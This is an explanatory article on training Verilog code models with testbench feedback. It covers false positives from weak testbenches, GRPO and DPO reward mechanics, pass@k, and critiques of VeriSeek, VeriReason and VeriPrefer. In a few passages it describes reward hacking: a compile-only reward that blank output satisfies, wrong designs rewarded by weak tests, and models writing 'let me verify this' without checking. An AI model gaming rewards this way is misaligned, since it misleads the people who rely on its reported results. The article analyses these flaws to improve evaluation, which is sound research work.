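# Testbench feedback as a training signal for self-correcting code models

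## Testbenches, and how a test result becomes a training signal

Training on test feedback can improve language models that write code. The model writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and the training procedure uses the results to adjust the model. For ordinary software, the tests are mostly unit tests, which are short checks that call a function and compare its answer with an expected one. For computer chips, the equivalent is a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks the outputs.

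Researchers were training models this way on software by 2022, and on hardware by 2025. A higher test score after training can have several causes. The model may have learned to find its own mistakes, or to pass those particular tests. It may also just write correct code more often on problems it could already solve with enough tries.

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification, or checking that a design does what it should, takes 60 to 70% of the cost and schedule of developing an integrated circuit. If a fault isn't caught before manufacture, the company may have to make the chip again.

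### A counter that wraps after 9

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit at register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog. A register is a small piece of memory inside the circuit, and the RTL code specifies what each register will hold next. *BEHAVE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for hardware design, contrasts RTL, which specifies how computation and data transfers are spread across clock cycles, with an untimed Python program.

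The clock is a signal that switches steadily between 0 and 1. In the example here, registers change only at the moment it rises. Take a counter with a four-bit register `q` that should count from 0 to 9 and then start again at 0. It has one further input, `reset`, which sends `q` back to 0 at the next rising edge. The heart of it is four lines of Verilog:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)        q <= 0;
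  else if (q == 9)  q <= 0;
  else              q <= q + 1;
```

If a model leaves out the line with the 9 in it, the code is still valid Verilog and the circuit still counts. But four bits can hold values up to 15, so the circuit counts past 9 and returns to 0 only after 15.

A testbench for the counter needs the three parts that *PRO-V-R1* (2025) lists: a generator for the inputs (the stimulus), a functional model that computes the correct outputs, and a validator that compares the counter's outputs with the model's. If the functional model is another circuit that engineers assume is correct, they call it the golden reference. Suppose the stimulus holds `reset` at 1 for one clock edge, then sets it to 0 and runs the clock for eight cycles, and the validator compares the outputs after each cycle.

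| Clock edges since reset | 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counter | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Counter without the wrap line | 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

The run ends at 8, where the two circuits still agree, so the testbench passes both. Passing the second circuit is a false positive, meaning that the tests accept wrong code. Two more cycles would have exposed the error, but a longer run does not catch every bug. A counter that ignores `reset` whenever `q` is 7 would pass a run of a million cycles in which `reset` stays at 0.

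So the choice of inputs matters as well as their number. Engineers write directed tests for situations they expect to cause trouble, and add random inputs within limits they set. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds in its benchmark of 156 exercises from the teaching website HDLBits. Its testbenches compare a model's circuit with a golden solution at clock edges, and the random patterns run for a few hundred to several thousand cycles. The faulty counter would fail a test that long. Many testbenches are far weaker. *NotSoTiny* (2025) describes project testbenches that accepted 95 to 97% of the generated code that compiled.

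### Correct designs that fail

Tests can also reject correct code, a false negative. This often happens because the specification leaves something open. "A counter with a reset" does not specify whether a 1 or a 0 triggers the reset, or whether the reset waits for the clock. In University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Mod-10 Counter state table*, a course handout for this same kind of counter, the reset acts on a 0 to suit the students' circuit board. A correct solution to that exercise would fail a testbench that signals reset with a 1. The VerilogEval team went through the HDLBits exercises by hand to remove such ambiguity.

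*A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) reports several cases in which the testbench did not match the specification. One specification let a circuit mark its output as valid either as soon as the eighth input bit arrived or one cycle later, but the testbench passed only designs that waited. A divider failed because its testbench required a handshake signal that the specification never mentioned. In a third case, the specification and the testbench used different names for the same module.

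Simulators add errors of their own. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models review circuits, includes an audit of 120 designs and their testbench results, which found that six had failed because of the simulation and not because of faulty logic. In two of the six, the reference circuit started at 0 because of a start-up statement that hardware tools cannot turn into a circuit. The designs under review had no such statement, so they disagreed with the reference before the first clock edge and failed one comparison each, out of 100 and 199 respectively. The benchmark had counted 118 "false acceptances" against its twelve model reviewers, and 59 of them were for these six designs, whose logic was not at fault.

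Training also needs far more testbenches than engineers have written by hand, and one remedy is to have a language model write them too. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026), an overview of AI in electronic design automation (EDA), reports on three systems that do this. AutoBench had an overall pass rate of 52.18%, CorrectBench 70.13% and ConfiBench 72.22%, so more than a quarter of the testbenches from even the best system failed.

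### Simulation and proof

Simulation checks only the inputs that somebody chose. Formal equivalence checking reasons symbolically about two designs and tries either to prove that they behave alike on every input or to find an input on which they differ. For the faulty counter, it would return ten cycles in which `reset` stays at 0. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulation gives partial coverage and may miss corner cases, while equivalence checking covers every input state but takes more computing and needs a golden design to compare against.

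How much this matters depends on the circuit. The counter has 16 possible register values and two settings of `reset`, so an engineer could try all 32 combinations. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion.

A proof holds only under its assumptions, which can be easy to overlook. Suppose `q == 9` in the code is replaced with `q >= 9`. After a reset, the new counter behaves exactly like the old one because `q` never exceeds 9. But if both start at 12, the old one moves to 13 while the new one drops to 0. An equivalence checker that allows any starting value will therefore report a difference between two correct counters, while one that assumes an initial reset will not. And if the golden design contains a mistake, a proof of equivalence shows only that the other design has the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues warn more generally that a design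 can pass every available check without doing what its designers intended.

### Four routes from a test result to training

A testbench run can return only pass or fail, or it can return more detail, such as the share of comparisons that matched, the cycle of the first mismatch, or a compiler error message. Developers can train models on these results in four main ways.

The simplest way to turn test results into a training signal is to filter. The model writes many designs, the developers discard the ones that fail, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the rest. The model learns nothing from the failures, and it learns to imitate any faulty design that passes. The check can be something other than simulation. According to Collini and colleagues, VeriThoughts, a family of Verilog models from 2025, was fine-tuned on specifications and code that had been through formal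 verification.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on the failures. Each training example pairs a better and a worse answer to the same problem, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. An answer that passes the testbench can be paired with one that fails. But the correct counter and the faulty one get the same result on the eight-cycle testbench, so the data doesn't distinguish them.

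In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and the update makes answers with high rewards more probable. When an automatic check such as a testbench decides the reward, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The algorithm also needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, so that it reinforces an answer only when the reward is higher than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older of the two common methods, typically trains a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same problem several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per problem than PPO because an answer's score in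 GRPO depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

The last route is to train the model on repairs. The input is a broken design, often with the test output that exposed the fault, and the target is a version that passes. A false negative from the testbench labels a working design as broken, and a false positive ends the repair before the design is correct.

### Four answers in a GRPO group

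In GRPO, the quantity that scales the update for each answer is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers the counter problem four times. Answer A is correct, B wraps after 15, C counts downwards and D does not compile. Only A passes a twelve-cycle testbench, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. A's advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Both A and B pass the eight-cycle testbench, so the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

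| Answer | Reward, 12 cycles | Advantage, 12 cycles | Reward, 8 cycles | Advantage, 8 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| B: wraps after 15 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| C: counts downwards | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| D: does not compile | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

Under the weaker testbench, training reinforces B exactly as much as it reinforces the correct design. GRPO cannot correct this because it takes the checker's marks as given, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) states explicitly. The same advantage also applies to every token (word fragment) in the answer, so training reinforces B's omission of the wrap line as much as its correct handling of `reset`.

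Bay and Yearick prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the update on a problem equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by a contrast, which is the average direction that favours the passing answers minus the average direction that favours the failing ones. In the eight-cycle case, B makes up half of the passing side. The standard deviation is larger there, at 0.5 against 0.433, because it depends on how evenly the marks split, not on whether they are right.

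*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a passing answer equals the square root of the ratio of fails to passes in its group, so rarer passes get larger advantages. If a model writes four wrong designs and one passes the tests anyway, that design gets +1.73, the largest advantage possible in a group of four.

When all four rewards are equal, each one equals the mean and the group gives no training signal. Four copies of B under the eight-cycle testbench would earn 1, 1, 1, 1, and training would not correct the error. Hard problems often give no signal because every attempt fails. With a success rate of 5%, a group of four has about an 81% chance of containing only failures or only passes, and a group of eight has about a 66% chance. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight that give no signal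 at 44%.

Published advantages can differ slightly from those above. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size and would change +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.5 and −0.5. Two variants, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, make other changes: Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal. None of these changes distinguishes A from B when both have a reward of 1.

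### Counting passes: pass@k

The usual score for code models is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated answers passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, gave the estimator that most later work uses. The model writes n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and c of them pass. Then

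pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no pass. With 20 answers of which 5 pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is about 81%. A tempting shortcut is to take the pass rate of 25% and compute 1 − (1 − 0.25)^5, which comes to 76%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased.

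Codex solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' 164 Python problems with one answer each and 70.2% with 100 answers each. As they point out, the second figure assumes that someone with prior knowledge of the tests picks the best answer, which a user who wants a single working program can't do. Also, c counts every pass, including those by incorrect designs, so each false positive raises the score.

Comparing pass@k at small and large k helps show what training has added. If pass@1 rises while pass@100 stays the same, the model has become more reliable at producing solutions it could already write. A rise at large k on new problems is harder to explain that way, if the tests are good.

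### What the model may have learned

A model that scores better after training may have gained any of three abilities, and each needs its own experiment. The last row of the table describes a failure that can be mistaken for an ability.

| | What the model has to work with | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | The specification | pass@1 rises on unseen problems, under tests that played no part in training |
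| Feedback-driven revision | Its own failing code and the test output | It repairs more designs than it would solve by starting afresh, and the gain disappears when the output is blank or belongs to another design |
| Self-checking | Its own code, with no test result | It corrects wrong designs and leaves right ones alone |
| Memorised fix | Any of these | Corrections work on familiar bugs, problems or tests and fail when those change |

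For the faulty counter, the testbench output might be "cycle 10: expected 0, got 10". A model that can use feedback will infer from this that the wrap line is missing. But a second attempt often succeeds just because the model gets another try, which is why the comparison with a fresh answer matters. A further control is to replace the output with output from another circuit. If the repair rate does not fall, the model was not using the output.

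To check itself, the model would have to trace its own code to the tenth cycle and notice the problem unprompted. A remark such as "let me verify this" in its reasoning is weak evidence of checking, since a model can learn to write the remark without doing the work. Experimenters also have to count the correct designs that the model breaks. If 40 of 100 designs are wrong, and the model repairs ten of those but breaks ten that were right, 40 are still wrong.

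Training on revisions can also improve a model's first answer, which raises the final score even if the model has become no better at revising. If a paper reports only the final score, readers can't tell whether the model improved at revising or only at first answers.

Changing a familiar exercise can reveal whether a model has memorised a fix. For example, a model trained on the counter could be asked to repair one that should wrap after 11. If it inserts `q == 9`, it has memorised the fix for the original counter. Renaming the signals, planting a different bug in the same circuit or writing a new testbench would also work.

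### From software to hardware

The early work was on software and began with a weaker check than a test suite. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022) introduced CompCoder, a system trained with a reward of +1 for a program that compiled and −1 for one that did not. The paper notes that a string of blanks can compile, so a model could get the full reward for writing nothing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

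CodeRL, from the same year, used unit tests and trained a critic network to predict whether a program would work, which gave the code-writing model denser feedback than a single result at the end. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained PPOCoder with PPO. The model received +1 for passing all unit tests, −0.3 for failing any of them, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a failure to compile. Because this reward arrives only once per program, they added a score for structural similarity to a reference program. They also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and argued that this penalty reduces memorisation. However, the similarity score gives a correct program with an unusual structure a lower reward than one that resembles the reference.

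Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, objected that CodeRL learned from a fixed collection of programs and that both earlier systems gave a single reward to a whole program. RLTF generated new programs throughout training, and when an error message pointed to a line, it applied the penalty to that line. It also gave partial credit, with a reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × the share of tests passed. If each of twelve cycles counts as a test, the counter that wraps after 15 matches on nine and earns 0.675, closer to the 1 for a correct design than to the −0.3 for a design that gets nothing right. Partial credit rewards a struggling model for small improvements, but it also gives a high reward to a circuit that nobody could use. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) lists sparse rewards and unstable training as problems that remained after CodeRL, CompCoder, PPOCoder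 and RLTF.

Hardware followed later. In 2023, VerilogEval tested models by simulation but trained them with SFT on 8,502 pairs of code and descriptions written by a language model, without a testbench reward. By 2025, testbench results were also being used in training, for example as a GRPO reward for VeriReason, a family of Verilog models that its developers hoped would learn to check their own work.

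## VeriReason: a testbench reward intended to teach self-checking

*VeriReason* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO with testbench results as rewards not only raises test scores but also leads a model to develop "self-checking capabilities". The hope is that a model trained against a simulator will learn to catch its own mistakes without one.

The team trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a CodeLlama model with 7 billion. They sometimes expand GRPO as "Guided Reward Proximal Optimization", but the method is Group Relative Policy Optimization.

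### From 26,500 examples to 1,892

The training data started as RTLCoder, a GPT-generated collection of 26,500 specifications with matching Verilog. The VeriReason team dropped code with syntax errors, then had GPT-4.1 judge whether each design matched its specification and write out reasoning that leads to the code. Where a design didn't fully match, they generated a new one and checked its syntax. They also prompted GPT-4.1 to criticise its own reasoning, and if it proposed a better design, they added that design to the dataset. This self-criticism happens during data preparation, before GRPO begins.

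Next, an automated pipeline wrote a testbench for each design. Each testbench has at least 100 input vectors (sets of input values). Some vectors target stated requirements and edge cases, and others are random within limits. The team checked that the testbenches could tell known good designs from known bad ones. They also stored each golden design's outputs, so during training the simulator runs only the new answer and compares its outputs with the stored ones.

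However, language models wrote these golden designs, so any mistake that GPT-4.1 overlooked carries over to the testbenches. The testbenches also apply a hundred vectors, fewer than VerilogEval's, so a design could pass in training and still fail on the benchmark.

The last step kept problems of medium difficulty, based on the rewards a Qwen2.5 model earned when it attempted each one. A passing answer earns 2. Wang, Sun and colleagues kept a problem if the mean reward was between 0.3 and 1.8 and the standard deviation was above 0.1. The second condition removes problems that would give GRPO little or no signal. All the steps together left 1,149 hard problems and 743 easy ones, a total of 1,892, or about 7% of the original collection.

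Training then consisted of SFT on the reasoning and the code, followed by GRPO with eight answers per problem. During GRPO, the model gets no information about which output was wrong and no second try at a failed design.

### Half marks for a design that fails

The reward for each answer depends on the testbench and on how the code looks:

- 2.0 if the design passes the testbench
- 0.1 + S if it only compiles, where S is a structural similarity score
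- 0 otherwise

The similarity score compares abstract syntax trees (ASTs). An AST is the tree of nested statements and expressions that a parser builds from code. For each part of the tree, the score adds 0.6 times a similarity term and 0.5 times a coverage term, subtracts 0.3 times a redundancy term, and weights the result. If S is 1, a failing design that closely resembles the golden one earns 1.1, more than half of the reward for a working circuit. (The printed coefficients would even allow 1.2, if the weights sum to 1 and nothing caps the score.)

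RLTF gives partial credit for tests passed, but VeriReason's partial credit does not depend on the design's behaviour. A design that is wrong in one rare case can receive as much credit as one that is wrong on every cycle if their code is equally similar to the reference.

Partial credit gives GRPO a signal on hard problems where every answer fails. The table shows two invented groups of four answers, one with a correct design and one without. Two answers in the second group don't compile.

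| Answer | Reward | Advantage, group with a correct design | Advantage, group without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct design | 2.0 | +1.47 | (none in group) |
| Near copy that fails | 1.1 | +0.24 | +1.47 |
| Looser match that fails | 0.6 | −0.44 | +0.38 |
| Does not compile | 0 | −1.26 | −0.92 each |

When a group has no correct design, GRPO reinforces the failing near copy as strongly as it reinforced the correct design in the other group. Even when a correct design is present, GRPO slightly reinforces the near copy. The filter would not remove a problem like this, because the second group's mean of 0.43 and standard deviation of 0.46 are both within the limits.

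This may help a weak model learn what a register, a reset or a state machine usually looks like in Verilog, but it seems much less suited to teaching a model to check its work. A near copy with one remaining bug already scores 1.1, and finding the bug adds only 0.9.

### VeriSeek rewarded structure alone

*Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) had already used a structural reward to train VeriSeek with PPO. The reward compared each answer with a reference design and used no testbench. The roughly 800 reference designs came from OpenCores, a repository of open-source hardware.

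The comparison is meant to suit Verilog, where many blocks run in parallel and two modules can behave identically even if their blocks are in a different order. The algorithm strips variable names and constants from both syntax trees, then compares the trees from the top down. Two nodes of different types score 0, and two matching nodes without children score 1. Otherwise, the algorithm pairs each child of one node with the most similar unused child of the same type in the other, regardless of order, then adds up the scores and divides by the larger number of children. The reward is 10 times the result, with −5 for code that the parser can't read and −10 for output that isn't code.

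The counter shows what this measures. In the golden version, the outer `if` statement has three children: the condition `reset`, the assignment of 0, and a nested `if` that handles the wrap. Without the wrap line, two of the three still find a match, so the statement scores 2/3. Now take a correct counter in a more compact style:

```verilog
if (reset || q == 9) q <= 0;
else                 q <= q + 1;
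```

This correct counter's condition is an OR expression instead of a single signal, and its last branch is an assignment instead of a nested `if`. Only one child matches, so the counter scores 1/3, half the broken counter's score. A counter that wraps after 11 gets the full score of 1 because the algorithm discards constants.

VeriReason avoids the worst of this problem. Any design that passes the testbench earns 2.0 regardless of how it looks, so the distortion affects only failing answers.

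Rewarding structure alone improved VeriSeek's test results. On VerilogEval, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 58.4% to 61.6%, while the share of answers that compiled rose much more, from 76.3% to 85.1%. On RTLLM 2.0, a set of 50 design tasks, pass@1 rose from 30.1% to 31.9%. When Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the trees in fixed order instead, pass@1 fell to 27.5%, so the order-free matching seems to matter.

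They also found that the pass rate peaked at about step 50 of 150 and then declined. They attribute this to a mismatch between the reward and the evaluation, because similarity to one reference can't capture everything a specification requires.

Since a structural reward can add 3.2 points on VerilogEval without any testbench, some of VeriReason's gain may have come from the structural part of its reward. The developers did not report a run with only the structural part or only the testbench part, so it is unclear how much the testbenches contributed.

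### How often the training answers passed

The training curves give a rough idea of how often the 7B model had a testbench pass to learn from. Its mean reward moved between 0.50 and 0.65. A pass earns 2, so passes made up at most 25% to 33% of the answers, assuming no answer earned less than 0. The share was lower if failing answers earned some reward; for example, it was only 6% to 16% if they earned 0.4 on average.

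At least two thirds of the answers therefore failed, and GRPO ranked those by whether they compiled and how closely they resembled the golden design. A low pass rate is not a fault in itself, because the filter had removed the easiest problems. But a rising reward isn't good evidence that more circuits worked. The 1.5B model's mean reward rose from about 0.5 to 0.8, which in principle could have happened without any answer passing the testbench.

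The spread of the rewards also suggests that the testbench often gave GRPO no contrast between passing and failing answers to the same problem, which is the signal it can add. For the 7B model, the reported standard deviation stayed between 0.09 and 0.14. A group of eight with one pass at 2.0 and seven failures at 1.1 has a standard deviation of 0.30, and every other mix of passes and failures has at least that much. If the curve shows the average spread within groups, then in more than half of the groups either all eight answers passed or all eight failed. If it shows the spread over all answers together, passes were very rare, which would also make such contrasts uncommon.

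### SFT supplied most of the improvement

The team measured pass@1 before training, after SFT and after GRPO. VerilogEval-Machine has 143 problems with machine-written specifications, and VerilogEval-Human has 156 with human-written specifications.

| Model | Specifications | Before | After SFT | After GRPO | Points from SFT | Points from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Machine | 25.6 | 38.6 | 44.7 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
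| Qwen 1.5B | Human | 8.3 | 17.8 | 23.5 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3B | Machine | 48.4 | 51.9 | 55.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3B | Human | 21.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 7B | Machine | 52.7 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 7B | Human | 23.9 | 43.4 | 47.9 | 19.5 | 4.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Machine | 26.1 | 41.1 | 51.3 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Human | 18.8 | 23.2 | 27.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

GRPO helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.9 to 10.2 points, and that consistency counts in its favour, but SFT added more in seven of them. The smallest GRPO gain, 1.9 points on 156 problems, is about three more problems solved. No run continued SFT for longer, so part of GRPO's gain might come from extra training of any kind.

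The advertised 2.8-fold improvement in first attempts is the smallest model's rise from 8.3% to 23.5% on the Human problems after both training stages. SFT more than doubled the score, and GRPO then multiplied it by 1.3. GRPO multiplied the 7B model's score on the same problems by 1.1.

VeriReason's other headline figure, 83.1% on VerilogEval-Machine, is a pass@5 score, just above the 83.0% of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. With one attempt each, GPT-4 Turbo scored higher, with 72.5% to VeriReason's 69.8%.

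The total gain also depends on the starting score. *LLM4RTL* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 36.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the Human problems, while the VeriReason team measured 23.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Different prompts or model variants could explain the gap. Using the higher baseline reduces the 7B gain from 24 points to less than 12, though the gain from SFT to GRPO stays the same.

Collini and colleagues independently tested VeriReason on a newer version of VerilogEval and on VeriThoughts, a benchmark that uses formal equivalence checking. With the benchmarks' own prompts, VeriReason-3B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-3B by 24.9% to 18.8% on VerilogEval and by 53.4% to 42.8% on VeriThoughts. Weak testbenches can't explain the lead on VeriThoughts, but the prompt may explain much of it. When Collini and colleagues asked for a structured output format, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, without VeriReason's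 training, rose to 66.1% on VeriThoughts, above VeriReason-3B's best result there with any prompt. On VerilogEval, VeriReason-3B kept its lead with that format.

The 7B results are weaker. VeriReason-7B led 34.4% to 31.4% on VerilogEval but trailed 59.1% to 61.5% on VeriThoughts, and its VerilogEval lead disappeared with the structured format. Collini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for one benchmark does not guarantee general gains. Their 7B comparison may not have tested GRPO, however. They describe the model as trained with SFT and GRPO, but the 7B Qwen model on VeriReason's project page is an SFT version.

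### Does a better first attempt show self-checking?

VeriReason's training may have taught self-checking. If a model checked its design before submitting it, fewer first attempts would contain errors, and GRPO did reduce errors for every model tested. The reward also allows any reasoning that leads to working code, and checking should help. VeriReason has room to check its design because it writes out its reasoning before the code, which makes generation 2.5 to 3 times slower.

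In an example on the project page, the model designs a 4-bit adder. In its reasoning, it calculates that two 4-bit inputs and a carry can add up to 31, which needs a fifth bit. A model that skipped this step might lose the carry, so the reasoning plausibly prevents an error.

But preventing an error by planning is different from finding one in finished code. In the adder example, the model lists the requirements, chooses the registers and summarises the design before writing the code, but it doesn't check the code afterwards. If it had written `adder_result[2:0]` for the sum instead of `adder_result[3:0]`, no later step would have caught the mistake.

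*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), on another Verilog model, describes something closer to checking, though in a single example picked by the model's own developers. The problem numbered the input bits in an unusual way. In its reasoning, the model first had trouble with the numbering, then resolved the doubt on reflection and settled on the right declaration. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 chose a different declaration and got the logic wrong.

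Several other changes would also raise first-attempt accuracy. After training, the model may know more Verilog, plan better, produce code that compiles more reliably, or be more consistent at designs it could already write. The pass@5 figures partly fit the last explanation. GRPO raised the 7B model's pass@1 by 6.4 and 4.5 points on the two sets of problems, but its pass@5 by only 3.2 and 2.2. CodeLlama showed the opposite pattern on the Human problems, gaining 4.3 points at pass@1 and 8.4 at pass@5. Five attempts are also too few to show the limits of what a model can write.

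The VeriReason experiments measure only whether the submitted code passes, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. VeriReason reports no test of whether the model finds errors in a finished design, so self-checking remains the team's interpretation of the scores.

The *Program Schedule* (2026) of GLSVLSI, a chip design symposium, lists a conference version of the paper, with the same title and five authors, as a talk on June 24, 2026. The listing gives no results, so it adds no evidence on whether the model checks its own work.

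## VeriPrefer: the same test results used as preferences, scores and filters

VeriReason combined testbench results and structural credit in a single reward, so we can't tell from its scores whether another use of the same test results would have worked better. *Insights from Verification* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind VeriSeek, makes that comparison and introduces VeriPrefer, a family of Verilog models trained with DPO. On one base model, the team used the same testbenches to pick the better of two answers for DPO, to compute a reward for PPO, and to select answers for more SFT, and only DPO gave a clear improvement.

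### Building a testbench around existing code

The designs came from PyraNet, a collection of 692,238 Verilog entries that commercial language models wrote and rated for quality. *VeriLadder* (2026), a paper on Verilog datasets, lists a syntax check for PyraNet but no formal check. Wang and colleagues kept the top two quality levels, had a language model write a detailed specification from each design's code, and fine-tuned six open models on the resulting 86,672 examples.

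For the testbenches they took the 8,291 designs with more than 50 lines, because the fine-tuned models could already write simple ones. GPT-4o then worked through four steps for each design:

1. Analyse: using only the specification, GPT-4o picks three important functions and five test cases.
2. Draft: it writes a testbench that applies those cases and prints the expected and actual outputs. If the testbench doesn't compile, it gets the error log and tries again.
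3. Improve: a simulator measures line coverage, the share of the design's lines that run during the test. If coverage is below 90%, GPT-4o adds cases aimed at the lines that never ran.
4. Rectify: the simulator runs the original design against the testbench. Where the outputs disagree, the prompt tells GPT-4o to change the expected output to match the actual one.

The team discarded designs that used up their attempts, which left 6,704 testbenches.

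The coverage step would have caught the weak testbench for the counter that wraps after 9. In an eight-cycle run, `q` never reaches 9, so the assignment that resets it never runs and the coverage report flags that line. But if the original design had no wrap line, a couple of cycles would cover every line and the report would flag nothing.

The last step would write this bug into the testbench. From a specification that asks for a count from 0 to 9, GPT-4o would expect 0 on the tenth cycle. The original design outputs 10, so GPT-4o would change the expected value to 10. The testbench would then fail a correct counter and pass the broken one.

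The step makes sense because language models can't run the code and often get expected outputs wrong. Many disagreements will therefore be mistakes in the testbench, but the procedure treats every disagreement that way. The harm also depends on the specification, which a language model wrote from the same code. If it describes a counter that runs to 15, then the specification, design and testbench all agree. Training suffers when the specification describes what the designer seems to have intended and the code does something else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the testbenches don't cover every function, but they don't report how many expected outputs the last step changed.

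### From two answers to a DPO pair

The fine-tuned model writes two designs for each specification, and the one that passes more test cases becomes the preferred answer. The preferred design doesn't have to be correct, so one that passes two of five cases is preferred over one that passes a single case. For the 7B Qwen2.5-Coder model, the 6,704 testbenches gave 1,796 preference pairs.

Call the specification x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the other one y⁻. The loss for a pair is

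loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy of the SFT model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Each ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes y⁺ about 22,000 times more probable (e¹⁰) and y⁻ less probable by the same factor. The bracket becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2, σ rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. Factors this large are possible because an answer's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so small changes to each token compound. Once the model separates a pair this well, the loss is nearly flat and the pair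 has little further effect on training.

The DPO loss depends on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall even if both become less probable, as long as y⁻ drops proportionally more. It doesn't depend on how many more test cases the better answer passed, so five to four counts the same as five to zero. Using only the order gives DPO some protection against faulty tests. If a wrong expected output fails both designs, both scores drop by one and the order stays the same. If it fails only the correct design, the pair can end up in the wrong order.

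Wang and colleagues drop every pair in which either design fails to compile. Keeping the pairs in which only one design compiles roughly doubled the data, to 3,560 pairs, but made the model worse. Pass@1 fell from 52.4% to 49.3% on RTLLM v2 and from 49.3% to 47.6% on VerilogEval v2, a chat-style version of the human-written VerilogEval problems. One likely reason is that the preferred design in an added pair only has to compile, so DPO may reinforce a design that passes no tests.

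Dropping these pairs may make the model more likely to write code that doesn't compile, because none of the remaining pairs train it to avoid such code. After DPO, 85.2% of the 14B Qwen model's answers to RTLLM v2 compiled, down from 95.2%, though slightly more of its answers passed the tests.

### One model, three uses of the test results

The main comparison starts from the fine-tuned 7B Qwen2.5-Coder. Filtered SFT continues training on the preferred designs alone, while PPO uses the fraction of test cases passed as its reward.

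| Training | RTLLM v2, pass@1 | RTLLM v2, pass@5 | VerilogEval v2, pass@1 | VerilogEval v2, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49.8 | 62.5 | 47.8 | 64.3 |
| then filtered SFT | 49.7 | 61.9 | 48.0 | 64.8 |
| then PPO | 49.3 | 58.4 | 45.4 | 59.4 |
| then DPO | 52.4 | 66.4 | 49.3 | 64.7 |

DPO's lead in the table is small. With 20 answers to each of RTLLM v2's 50 tasks, 2.6 points is 26 more passes among 1,000 answers. VeriPrefer reports the best result from three sampling temperatures and no repeated training runs. Its main results also give slightly different scores for the SFT model than the table does, most notably 64.5% for pass@5 on RTLLM v2, which would cut DPO's gain there from 3.9 points to 1.9.

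Filtered SFT changed almost nothing, perhaps because the model was imitating designs it had written itself. The filter also seems to have been loose. It kept 1,796 designs, one for every pair, so unless every preferred design passed all its test cases, some of the designs it kept passed only some of them. DPO used the same designs but also compared each one with the worse answer in its pair.

That comparison provides information the SFT model lacked. Wang and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on both answers in each pair. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the tokens in a text. The design that passed more tests had the lower perplexity in only 52.3% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

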